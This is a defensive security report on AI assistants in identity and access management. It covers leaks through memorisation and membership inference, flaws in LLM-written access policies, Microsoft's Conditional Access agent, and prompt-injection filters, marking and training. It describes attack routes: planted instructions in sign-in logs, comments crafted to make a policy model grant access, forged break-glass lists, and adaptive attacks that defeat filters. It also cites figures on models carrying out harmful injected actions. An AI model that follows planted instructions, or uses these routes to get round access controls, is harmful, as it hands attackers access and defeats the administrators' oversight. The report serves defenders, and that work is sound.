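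These leaks are hard to detect afterwards because the log would show an authorised user asking a reasonable question, with no hostile text and no connection to an unknown server. It is better to test for them before launch by asking the assistant sensitive questions from an ordinary employee's account, and to repeat the test when the organisation connects a new source.

### What a model or index reveals about its contents

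Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports recovering hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. If a company trained a model on its access records, a user might similarly be able to extract an administrator's name or the reason for a policy exclusion.

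Membership inference asks a narrower question: was a particular record in the data? The attacker gives each candidate record *x* a score *s*(*x*), which should be higher for records that were in the data, and chooses a threshold *τ*:

guess "present" if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, otherwise guess "absent"

For a trained model, the score might measure how confidently the model predicts the record's exact wording. For a RAG product, the attacker can ask questions about a document and use the share of correct answers as the score. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more records that were present.

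The false alarms matter a great deal when few of the candidates are in the data. Suppose an attacker tests which of 1,000 employee accounts are on a list of 20 exempt from multifactor authentication. If the test identifies 60% of the exempt accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it finds 12 exempt accounts but also flags 49 ordinary ones, so only about one in five flagged accounts is exempt. That could still help an attacker who can easily try a stolen password on all 61.

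Tests for whether a RAG system stores a particular document have become fairly efficient. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks natural-sounding questions the system can answer only if it has the target document. The test took 30 questions and cost less than two US cents per document. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected about twice as many of the stored documents as earlier methods did.

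Membership inference has limited use against an identity assistant because the attacker must already know what a document says to write questions about it. A directory record is also much shorter, so there is less to ask about. If the assistant retrieves records without checking permissions, the attacker can ask for them directly. Membership inference is more useful when the assistant retrieves a record but has instructions not to reveal it, since its answers may still depend on the contents. If code removes forbidden records before retrieval, the answers can't depend on them.

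A vendor's promise not to train on customer data greatly reduces the risk that a model will memorise that data. Microsoft makes this promise for files uploaded to the Conditional Access agent, so a different customer should not be able to extract them from the model. The files could still leak while the agent is using them, and the promise doesn't cover search indexes or saved memories. It also doesn't cover internal information that was already public, such as an administrator's name in a code repository, which could have entered the training data from the web.

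The risk is greater for a company that trains its own model on access reviews or help-desk tickets. All its users may query the same model, although they have different rights to the records it was trained on. Directory permissions can't separate those records once training has mixed them into the model's parameters. Deleting a ticket doesn't remove what the model has memorised from it, so the company would have to keep sensitive records out of the training data.

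## When generated policies become access rights

A faulty access policy gives an attacker access until someone changes the policy, whereas a leak gives them only information about access.

A model drafts a policy as rules in a policy language. Ordinary software then checks that the rules are well formed, someone may test them, and an administrator approves them. A policy engine then applies them to every request. The engine contains no language model and follows whatever rules it receives, so people have to catch a bad rule before it reaches the engine.

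### Valid rules that allow too much

Cedar, a policy language developed at AWS, shows what the first check can and can't do. Its policies consist of permit and forbid rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. A separate schema lists the types of user, resource and attribute that the rules may mention. Cedar's validator rejects a rule that refers to anything outside the schema or misuses a value, but it doesn't check whether the rule matches what the organisation wanted.

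In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) describe a company that lets finance managers make payments only in business hours. The invoice also needs prior approval, unless the manager is on the corporate network. An obvious way to write this exception is to add a separate permit rule. The validator accepts the rule, but because it doesn't mention business hours, it lifts that restriction as well as the approval requirement, and managers on the corporate network can now issue payments at midnight.

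Current models often make mistakes like this. The researchers gave 375 written requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with one attempt at each. Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements and Opus for all of them, but only 33.6% of Astra's policies and 30.7% of Opus's passed every check of what the policy had to allow and refuse. This standard is strict, and on average the models passed more than 70% of the checks for each requirement. A policy could also fail by refusing access it should have allowed, which inconveniences users but doesn't create a security hole. An automated pipeline wrote the checks, and people and models reviewed only a sample, so some of the failed policies may reflect reasonable readings of ambiguous requirements.

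The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write policies in AWS's policy language. When they gave it lists of 35 to 180 specific access requests to allow or refuse, the policies handled 83.8% of the requests correctly on average. When they gave it loose descriptions of 47 existing policies, most of the results allowed some requests that the original refused and refused others that it allowed. The researchers inspected these policies and blamed the imprecise descriptions for making them too broad. Describing the same 47 policies in a structured format brought most of the results closer to the originals. GPT-4 is an old model, but administrators typing into a chat panel still tend to write loose descriptions.

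### What models leave out

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four recurring errors that compiling a policy doesn't reveal:

- The model sets refusal as the default but never writes the denial that the sentence requires.
- It drops a qualifier such as "for their team".
- It replaces a particular person, such as "the assigned nurse", with a role, so every nurse gets access.
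- It forgets to make refusal the default. A request that matches no rule then gets no definite answer, which some systems treat as permission.

The first error, a missing denial, can be harmless for a while because the default still refuses any request that no other rule allows. It becomes dangerous when another rule, perhaps one that a different team wrote years earlier, allows what the sentence was supposed to forbid.

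The researchers had Claude turn 372 access-control statements from an existing dataset into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. In the baseline, Claude received each statement with a single prompt. In the researchers' method, Claude first split the statement into parts, such as the subject, the action and any condition. Software compared these parts with a schema. Claude then wrote the rule and had up to three chances to fix errors. Further checks searched the original statement for words about ownership or status, such as "their own records" or "pending", and sent the rule back if it had no matching condition.

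The method raised the share of correct policies from 15.3% to 50.3%. Most of this gain came from producing a policy at all, since the single prompt yielded no usable code for 295 of the 372 statements. On the 77 statements for which both approaches produced code, the share rose from 74.0% to 90.9%.

| What the statement required | Single prompt | Researchers' method |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit denial | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
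| A condition on who owns the record | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A condition on the record's status | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

These samples are too small to give reliable error rates. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their safeguards reduced such failures to zero, but by their own count, one of the eight denials was still missing.

A policy counted as correct if it compiled, met style rules and passed two kinds of test, one with a request it should allow and one with a request it should refuse. The software built those tests from the same extracted parts as the rule, so if the extraction step lost the words "for their team", the rule and its tests would both omit them and the policy would still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that a policy matches the original intent, and they plan to separate test writing from rule writing. The ownership and status checks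 are stronger here because they use the original statement, though they only recognise wording that the researchers anticipated.

### One missing denial

Suppose an identity team gives a model this requirement: "Helpdesk staff may reset authentication factors, but nobody may use this function on an administrator's account." The model returns one Cedar rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"Helpdesk",
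  action == Action::"resetFactors",
  resource is Account
);
```

The rule covers the first half of the sentence. The second half needs another:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"resetFactors",
  resource is Account
) when { resource.isAdministrator };
```

For example, Omar, a helpdesk worker, asks to reset the authentication factors of Priya, a directory administrator. The policy should deny the request, but without the forbid rule it allows the reset. An attacker who takes over Omar's account, or persuades him over the phone to help, can then remove the second proof of identity from an administrator's account.

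The model may have left out the second half of the sentence by accident or because of text planted in a document it read. Unlike the *Text2NGAC* tests with planted sentences, the studies in this section measure only accidental errors, so their error rates don't indicate how often an attack would succeed. The same checks are still useful against both accidents and attacks, because they examine the finished policy, and this one lets Omar reset Priya's factors whatever the cause. But an attacker can choose an error that nobody is likely to test for.

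### Checking names and trying requests

Schema validation would not find the missing rule, because the helpdesk group, the action and the account type all exist, which makes the permit rule valid. Validation is good at catching invented names, such as an attribute the directory doesn't have.

The schema can also be wrong. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music app in which band members may download their band's tracks. If the schema stores "band member" as a plain text label on each user, a member of any band can download another band's album. The schema has to link each album to its band. Every later check uses the schema's vocabulary, so none can detect this mistake. An access system that records someone as an "auditor" without recording which application they audit would have the same problem.

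Test requests could reveal the missing rule, but only if one of them tries to reset an administrator's account. The faulty policy passes the two most obvious tests because it correctly allows a helpdesk employee to reset an ordinary account and prevents a marketing employee from doing the same.

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write the tests as well. Their system reads an application's code, comments and documentation, and one model writes an access policy from this evidence. A model from a different company then uses the same evidence to write test requests, each with the expected answer. They tried this on 228 public software projects that used Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, a language that derives access from relationships between users and objects.

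| Language | Policies or rules valid after automatic repair | Decisions that matched the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

The differences between languages probably have more to do with the complexity of the decisions tested than with the languages themselves. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Some mismatches also came from errors in the tests rather than the policies. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and found between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. A high score can be misleading too, because the tests from any one model exercised only 56% to 70% of the Cedar rules, and the remaining rules could have allowed almost anything without lowering the score.

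In one of the researchers' case studies, the developers of a photo-sharing app had let a single named user view a public album. The generated policy let any signed-in user view it, yet passed every test because its decisions matched all the expected answers. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalisation, and it probably is for an album with "public" in its name. The same generalisation would be serious in a payroll application, where the named user might be the only person approved to see the records.

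Using a second model helps when one model has a blind spot the other doesn't share, but it helps much less against planted text because both models read the same sources. Reparo instructs the model that writes the policy to look for exceptions in code comments, so a contributor might add a comment claiming that a certain user has special access. The first model could write a rule for that user, and the second could write a test that confirms it. This attack is an inference. Reparo gives code priority over a conflicting comment, but a project might have no code that addresses the claimed exception.

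### Searching every possible request

An identity team that already has a working policy can compare the new one with it. Let ρ stand for a request, which consists of a user, an action, a resource and circumstances such as the time. The new policy grants additional access if this condition holds:

∃ρ : allow(P_new, ρ) ∧ ¬allow(P_old, ρ)

The first question is whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refuses. Swapping the two policies tests the reverse, whether the new policy refuses any request that the old one allows. Together, the two answers give four possible results, which Vatsa and colleagues used to grade GPT-4's policies.

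| Does the new policy allow anything the old one refused? | Does it refuse anything the old one allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both policies allow the same requests |
| Yes | No | The new policy is more permissive |
| No | Yes | The new policy is stricter |
| Yes | Yes | Each policy allows something the other refuses |

There are too many possible requests to test one by one. Software can translate both policies into a logical formula that is true only for requests the new policy allows and the other denies. A solver, a program that works out whether any combination of values makes a formula true, then looks for such a request. If it finds none, this proves that the new policy grants no additional access.

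AWS built Zelkova to translate its IAM policies into such formulas. Its IAM Access Analyzer uses this kind of reasoning so customers can check whether an updated policy grants access that the existing one doesn't. Cedar has a symbolic compiler that makes the same comparison and can return a specific request as a counterexample. To demonstrate it, Vatsa and colleagues removed a forbid rule from the music app's policy by hand. The compiler returned a request in which the album's producer downloads a track that is still under embargo, which is the same kind of gap as Omar's request to reset Priya's factors.

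The comparison is less helpful when the change is supposed to grant access. If the helpdesk couldn't reset anyone's factors before, the new policy is more permissive by design. The solver might return a request to reset an ordinary employee's factors, and the reviewer would dismiss it as expected. The team therefore needs a second policy, *B*, which sets an upper limit on what any policy may allow. Here, *B* would refuse all factor resets on administrators' accounts:

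∃ρ : allow(P_new, ρ) ∧ ¬allow(B, ρ)

Any request that meets this condition is a mistake. AutoCedar builds such upper limits from the written requirements, along with lower limits that specify what the policy must allow. The lower limits catch rules that are too strict, which matters because locking out the security team can do as much damage as letting a stranger in.

Counterexamples also help the model correct its own work. In the RAISE experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a small model they had trained to write Cedar policies. They told it which checks its policies had failed and included an example request when the solver had produced one. The share of policies that passed every check rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. Telling the model only that it had failed raised the share by just two percentage points.

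The two comparisons catch different mistakes. AutoCedar sets limits only for actions that the requirements mention, so it would miss an extra rule about some other action. Comparing the new policy with the old one would reveal that rule. Neither comparison covers group membership. If an attacker joins the helpdesk group, the policy and the solver's answer stay the same.

### When the stated intent is wrong

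A solver can prove that a policy stays within a limit, but not that the limit is right. Vatsa and colleagues measured how often this matters in 200 cases with a known correct policy. With the same model, AutoCedar matched the correct policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 policies, all of which passed the checks it had generated, but 19 still differed from the correct policy. In 17 of those 19 cases, the generated limits required the policy to allow something that the correct one denied.

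Those misreadings were accidental, but an attacker who edits the source document can cause the same failure deliberately. For example, the contractor might add an account to a list of break-glass accounts. The model would treat the false list as a requirement, and the solver would prove that the policy satisfied it. Vatsa and colleagues warn that if a reviewer approves a wrong requirement, their system will "faithfully check the wrong boundary".

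AutoCedar records which sentence each requirement came from. This would help an investigator find the altered line, but only after someone suspected tampering. A better safeguard is to keep the old policy and the upper limits where people who can edit the source documents can't reach them. Comparing the new policy with the old one would then show the new exemption, even if the altered document made it look legitimate, though someone would still have to ask why it was there.

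### From suggestion to enforcement in Conditional Access

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent has its own process for turning suggestions into enforced policies. Conditional Access policies restrict sign-ins rather than grant entitlements, so they resemble Cedar's forbid rules. A policy therefore allows too much access when it leaves out someone who should have to meet its conditions.

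As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation describes different processes for new and existing policies. New policies always start in report-only mode, whether the agent creates them by itself or waits for approval. An administrator can then review the logged effects and decide whether to turn each policy on.

Phased rollout is on by default for new policies that the agent creates. Each policy moves through several evenly spaced phases, and administrators can change the number of days between them. Microsoft advises administrators not to start a rollout on a weekend or holiday in case they need to pause it.

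The agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves the suggestion, which takes one click. Microsoft describes the report-only stage and the phased rollout only for new policies. If the existing policy is already in force, an approved change probably takes effect straight away. An organisation that wants a trial period could make the change in a copy of the policy and run that copy in report-only mode first.

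Report-only mode is much better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too lenient. If a new policy would block half the finance department, the log shows hundreds of sign-ins that would have failed, and somebody investigates. An account that the policy wrongly excludes is harder to notice because its owner signs in as before, and a dormant account may not appear in the log at all until an attacker uses it. Phased rollout has the same weakness, because nobody complains about a condition they don't have to meet. The agent looks for policies with more exceptions than Microsoft recommends, which might draw attention to an extra exclusion. It also flags policies with no exceptions, since these could lock everyone out, and a false list of break-glass accounts would then be especially useful to an attacker.

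An organisation can also move the approval from Entra to ServiceNow. The agent then creates a ServiceNow change request for each new suggestion, stating the type of policy, the affected users or groups, and the reason for the recommendation. It monitors the request and can apply the change automatically once someone approves it. In June 2026, this feature was still in preview, so Microsoft might change it substantially before a full release.

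The link gives people in ServiceNow some control over sign-in rules. Approvers there might have no role in Entra and might never see the policy, only the agent's description of it. Someone who marked a change request as approved without authority might also be able to trigger the change. This is an inference from the documentation, and the agent's permissions may limit the risk. Those permissions allow the agent to create report-only policies but not to edit existing ones, and Microsoft doesn't explain whose permissions are used to apply an approved edit. An identity team could test this by approving a harmless change request and checking what happens in Entra.

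Even people who review these approvals carefully sometimes lack the information to decide well. According to Microsoft, when a suggestion draws on Defender's threat data, administrators with the Security Administrator role can open the alerts behind it. Those without the necessary permissions see only a summary, but they can still act on the suggestion.

When someone approves a suggestion to add users to a policy, the agent puts those users in a new group, and the approver becomes one of its owners. Group owners in Entra can normally change who belongs to their group. An attacker who later took over the approver's account might therefore be able to remove a user from the policy by removing them from the group, without editing the policy itself.

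A bad change can also outlast the agent. Microsoft says that removing the agent leaves the policies it created or updated in place but deletes the record of its activity and suggestions. If an organisation discovers that someone has tampered with the agent's guidance, the identity team should export that record before removing the agent, because it will need to find and check each policy. Entra's audit logs will help, but they attribute the agent's actions to its own identity or to the user who enabled it, so they won't show who tampered with the guidance.

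## Filters, prompt marking and model training as defences

Many of the attacks described so far fail if the model ignores the attacker's text. Vendors can make that more likely by filtering the text before it reaches the model, marking it as untrusted, or training the model to rank instructions by source.

Microsoft calls filtering and marking probabilistic defences, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. The same is true of training. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model follows the injected instructions, but it says detecting indirect injection deterministically is still an open research problem.

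### Filters that scan text before the model reads it

Prompt Shields is the filter Microsoft offers to developers who build AI applications on its Foundry platform. It is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages. It checks either a user's prompt or outside content, such as a document or the result of a tool call. According to Microsoft, it reports for each request whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. The developer chooses whether a detection blocks the text or only adds a note.

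For an identity assistant, the developer needs to switch on scanning of tool results, because sign-in records normally arrive that way. A filter that scanned only the chat box would check the administrator's honest question and miss the planted user name. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* also gives a maximum of 10,000 characters per prompt and five documents, so a product that retrieves hundreds of sign-in records would probably have to scan them in batches.

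Microsoft's guide to Prompt Shields gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how much protection a customer gets. False alarms are a particular problem with logs, which contain so much harmless text. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records would flag about 1,000 in a log of a million. If the log also contained ten planted entries and the filter caught nine, fewer than one in 100 flagged records would be a real attack. Scanning only the records that the assistant retrieves is more manageable, but a question that returns 50 harmless records would still have about a 5% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

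Microsoft suggests dealing with false alarms by adding notes instead of blocking, or by exempting trusted sources from the scan. Exempting sign-in logs is risky because they look like a trusted source but contain text from outsiders.

Judging from how such filters work, blocking could also help an attacker. Someone guessing passwords could try to hide the attempts by putting an easily recognised injection in the user agent of each one. An assistant that dropped flagged records would then leave those attempts out of its summary. It could reduce the risk by showing the administrator how many records it had withheld and where to find them.

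### Prompt filtering in Entra Internet Access

Microsoft also sells prompt filtering as part of its identity products. Entra Internet Access controls how employees' devices reach the internet, and Microsoft says the product's prompt filter extends Prompt Shields to network traffic. A company can therefore apply the filter to several AI applications without changing their code.

Software on each Windows computer sends internet traffic through Microsoft's service. The service decrypts the traffic, finds the prompt inside the request and scans it. If it detects an attack, it blocks the request before the prompt reaches the model. Microsoft has configured the service for common chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and administrators can add others by specifying where each application puts its prompts. A Conditional Access policy determines which users the filter covers.

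Microsoft's prompt injection protection requires a licence, software on every device and the decryption of employees' traffic. The decryption can use a certificate that Microsoft manages or one from the company, according to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Once the service reaches its rate limit, it blocks further requests, including harmless ones. In December 2025, when the feature was in preview, it scanned text but not files, didn't support Gemini, and truncated prompts longer than 10,000 characters. Microsoft has since made it generally available and may have relaxed some of these limits.

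Although the filter is part of an identity product, it would probably do little against text planted in sign-in logs. Microsoft says it inspects traffic between users and models. When an administrator asks Security Copilot about failed sign-ins, only the question leaves the administrator's computer. Security Copilot then fetches the records inside Microsoft's cloud, so a planted instruction would reach the model without passing through the filter. This gap is inferred from the documentation. The filter is better suited to direct injection, such as an employee trying to make a chatbot break its rules.

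### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique Microsoft developed, changes the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. There are three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a randomised marker before and after the text. The attacker can't easily imitate the end of the text without knowing the marker.
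- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a code the model can read, such as base64. The name Karita becomes S2FyaXRh.

The attack on Gemini Cloud Assist shows why these versions might help. Tenable's planted text began by closing the data structure around it, which encoding would have prevented because the closing characters would have been encoded too. But the model has to decode the text to summarise it, so it still processes the attacker's instruction, and whether it follows that instruction depends on its training.

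Foundry offers the encoding version in preview, and it is off by default. Encoded text is longer, so it costs more to process, and a large document may no longer fit in the model's input. References to base64 also occasionally appear in the model's answers, which would confuse an administrator who had asked about sign-ins.

### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate protection

Developers often test a defence against a published collection of attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

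Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and a related method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues describe a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, so the result may not hold for the encoding that Foundry offers. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adapted ones. Adapted attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Prompt Shields was not among the filters tested.

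Unlike an outsider at a login page, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's score for each attempt against it. Someone who plants text in a sign-in log usually gets no feedback. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Given the gap between 1% and 95%, if a vendor reports that its assistant blocked 99% of attacks, an identity team should still ask whether the attackers knew about the defence and could keep trying. The attackers should include people, because on a selected set of scenarios the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one.

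### Training models to rank instructions

In instruction-priority training, a developer trains the model on practice conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, the system prompt might forbid the model to reveal a record that the user then asks for. The developer rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranking source. The system prompt ranks highest and retrieved content ranks lowest. Because this defence is part of the model, customers can use it without adding anything to their own systems.

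OpenAI compared GPT-5 Mini before and after such training. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system prompt and the application developer's message. It did as well as before on difficult science and mathematics questions, but became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how much people or graders preferred its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

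Training on a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the success rate by a factor of about 18. Direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time.

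OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so these figures probably make Astra look more secure than it is. They also describe attempted attacks in OpenAI's test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the previous model's figures have the same limitation and don't give the probability of a breach in a real company.

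### How often attacks succeed now

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, runs public competitions that give a more independent measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its answer gave no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt.

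Developers now use attacks collected in these competitions to test newer models. The table gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Reported by | Number of attacks in the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | 5.5% |
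| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | 8.5% |

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, as the different results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The companies used different sets of attacks, and Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Both sets were collected in advance, so these tests have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues describe, and an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better than 2.0%.

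Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that improves with practice, though for the coding tests it had practised on earlier models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that inspected tool results reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. With the same kind of filter, the attack success rate against another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to 11.

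All these tests used coding, browsing and general office tasks rather than an IAM product. They are still useful for judging identity assistants because a low success rate per attempt means something different when an attacker can try again and again. An outsider can do this with a sign-in log, because every failed login is another chance to plant text. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be:

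1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real attempts are not independent. At 0.56% per attempt, the same formula predicts that 200 attempts would succeed in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 out of 40, but Anthropic recorded successes in only 13. The successful attempts were concentrated in scenarios that were easier to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older result with a similar pattern. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, while the formula would give 99%.

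The 87% figure is also too high for a log because an entry has no effect until the assistant reads it. If an administrator asks one question about 200 failed sign-ins, all 200 texts may go into the same input and produce only one answer. The attacker also can't tell which wording worked. However, persistent attackers don't appear to run out of attacks that work. In the public competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

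### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries largely solved SQL injection, but prompt injection may never get a similar fix.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never be fully removed. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model can't, so filters, marking and training are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises companies to reduce the damage it can do. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

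David C also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection. Microsoft comes close to making that claim when it says its Entra filter "blocks adversarial prompts and jailbreak attempts before they reach AI models", although its own security team calls this kind of detection probabilistic.

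The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a more hopeful recent result. Professional attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in a test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on, including a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, so an identity vendor that builds its own assistant on the same model would probably need to provide similar safeguards itself. Even with the safeguards, the true success rate may be above zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successes about 5% of the time.

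A better reply to the NCSC's argument is that an incomplete defence can still be worthwhile. Microsoft defends probabilistic measures on the grounds that they make attacks harder. If a defence reduces the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 independent attempts on average instead of 100, and the probability of success within 200 attempts falls from 87% to about 18%. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. David C similarly recommends that companies monitor failed tool calls, since attackers usually need to refine their methods.

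According to Microsoft, Microsoft Defender raises alerts about injection attempts against Microsoft 365 Copilot from risky users, network addresses or sessions. If a planted instruction came from a SharePoint file, Defender also identifies the file. A filter can therefore be useful as an alarm even if a later attempt gets past it.

Lowering an attack's success rate helps less when the attack comes through sign-in logs than when it comes through documents or memories. An attacker can easily automate a thousand failed logins, and being noticed may even help the attacker by prompting an administrator to consult the assistant. With documents and memories, each attempt may require a new file or a user's click.

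### Attacks that contain no instruction

These defences are designed to stop the model from following the wrong instruction, so they offer little protection against a false statement. Almost all the document attacks categorised in Microsoft's guide to Prompt Shields are commands, such as commands to steal data or raise someone's privileges. A forged procedure that names the wrong approver for payroll access contains no command. With spotlighting, the model is told not to follow instructions in the document, but it still has to use the document's facts to answer the question. Instruction-priority training doesn't help either, because a false statement doesn't conflict with any instruction.

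The table applies the same reasoning to other data-level attacks. Tests of these defences directly support only the first row, and the other rows are inferences.

| Attack | Filter | Marking | Instruction-priority training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a sign-in log | Can catch it if the filter scans tool results | Can make the model less likely to obey | Can make the model less likely to obey |
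| False statement in a procedure document | Finds no command | Leaves the false fact readable | Finds no conflict between instructions |
| Extra account in an administrator's guidance file | Sees ordinary guidance | Can't be used, because the agent is supposed to follow the file | Treats the line as the administrator's instruction |
| False memory from an earlier conversation | May catch a command to save it | Works only if the product keeps the mark when it saves the text | May treat the memory as the user's own preference |
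| Careless approvals in past access reviews | Has no text to scan | Has no text to mark | Has no instructions to rank |

The guidance file is the hardest of these cases for a vendor to fix. A model that ignored the file would also ignore the real break-glass accounts listed in it. The product would need a reliable record of who wrote each line, which a Word document on a shared drive may not provide.

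False statements could become more common as models get better at resisting instructions. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 already resisted fixed instructions in the logs, but some cover stories still fooled it.

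## Limiting what a manipulated assistant can do

An organisation can also assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage when it does. Ordinary code has to enforce those limits, because a rule in the system prompt is just text that an attacker can override. This is the main principle of guidance that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published in September 2026. "The model is never the control," they say, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

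### The user's permissions or the agent's own

With on-behalf-of access in Entra, an agent gets only the permissions that both it and the user hold, according to Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

An administrator who can delete users can't do so through an agent that may only read groups. Entra also blocks agents from getting most of the dangerous permissions, such as the right to change every user account. These limits matter because if an assistant could do everything its user can, an attacker who fooled it could use permissions the user may never have needed. Microsoft says that over 90% of identities use less than 5% of the permissions they hold.

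Graeber also examined how on-behalf-of access appears in logs. He had an agent send a suspicious email for a user, then reconstructed the event from three logs. The mail log listed both the agent and the user, but with a Microsoft network address instead of the true one. The true address was in a log of calls to Microsoft's programming interface, and the agent's display name was in the sign-in log. No field records that the agent acted on someone's behalf, so Graeber inferred it from two other fields. These logs are still more informative than Gemini Cloud Assist's log, which records chat actions under the user's name. But none of the three shows whether the email was sent because the user asked for it or because of planted text.

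When an agent works under its own identity, its sign-ins go into a separate log for non-human accounts, so an investigator won't mistake them for an employee's. New installations of the Conditional Access agent work this way by default, and an organisation that moves an older installation to an agent identity can't move it back.

Microsoft normally advises administrators to use Privileged Identity Management (PIM), which gives them a powerful role only for the time they need it. For the Conditional Access agent, however, Microsoft warns against setting it up with an account whose role needs PIM activation, because the agent may fail to authenticate when it runs. If the agent runs under an administrator's account, following this advice leaves that account with powerful rights at all times. With an agent identity, the standing permissions belong to the agent and are much narrower. If the agent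 fails, Microsoft advises removing it, which also deletes its activity record, and enabling it again from an account with standing permissions.

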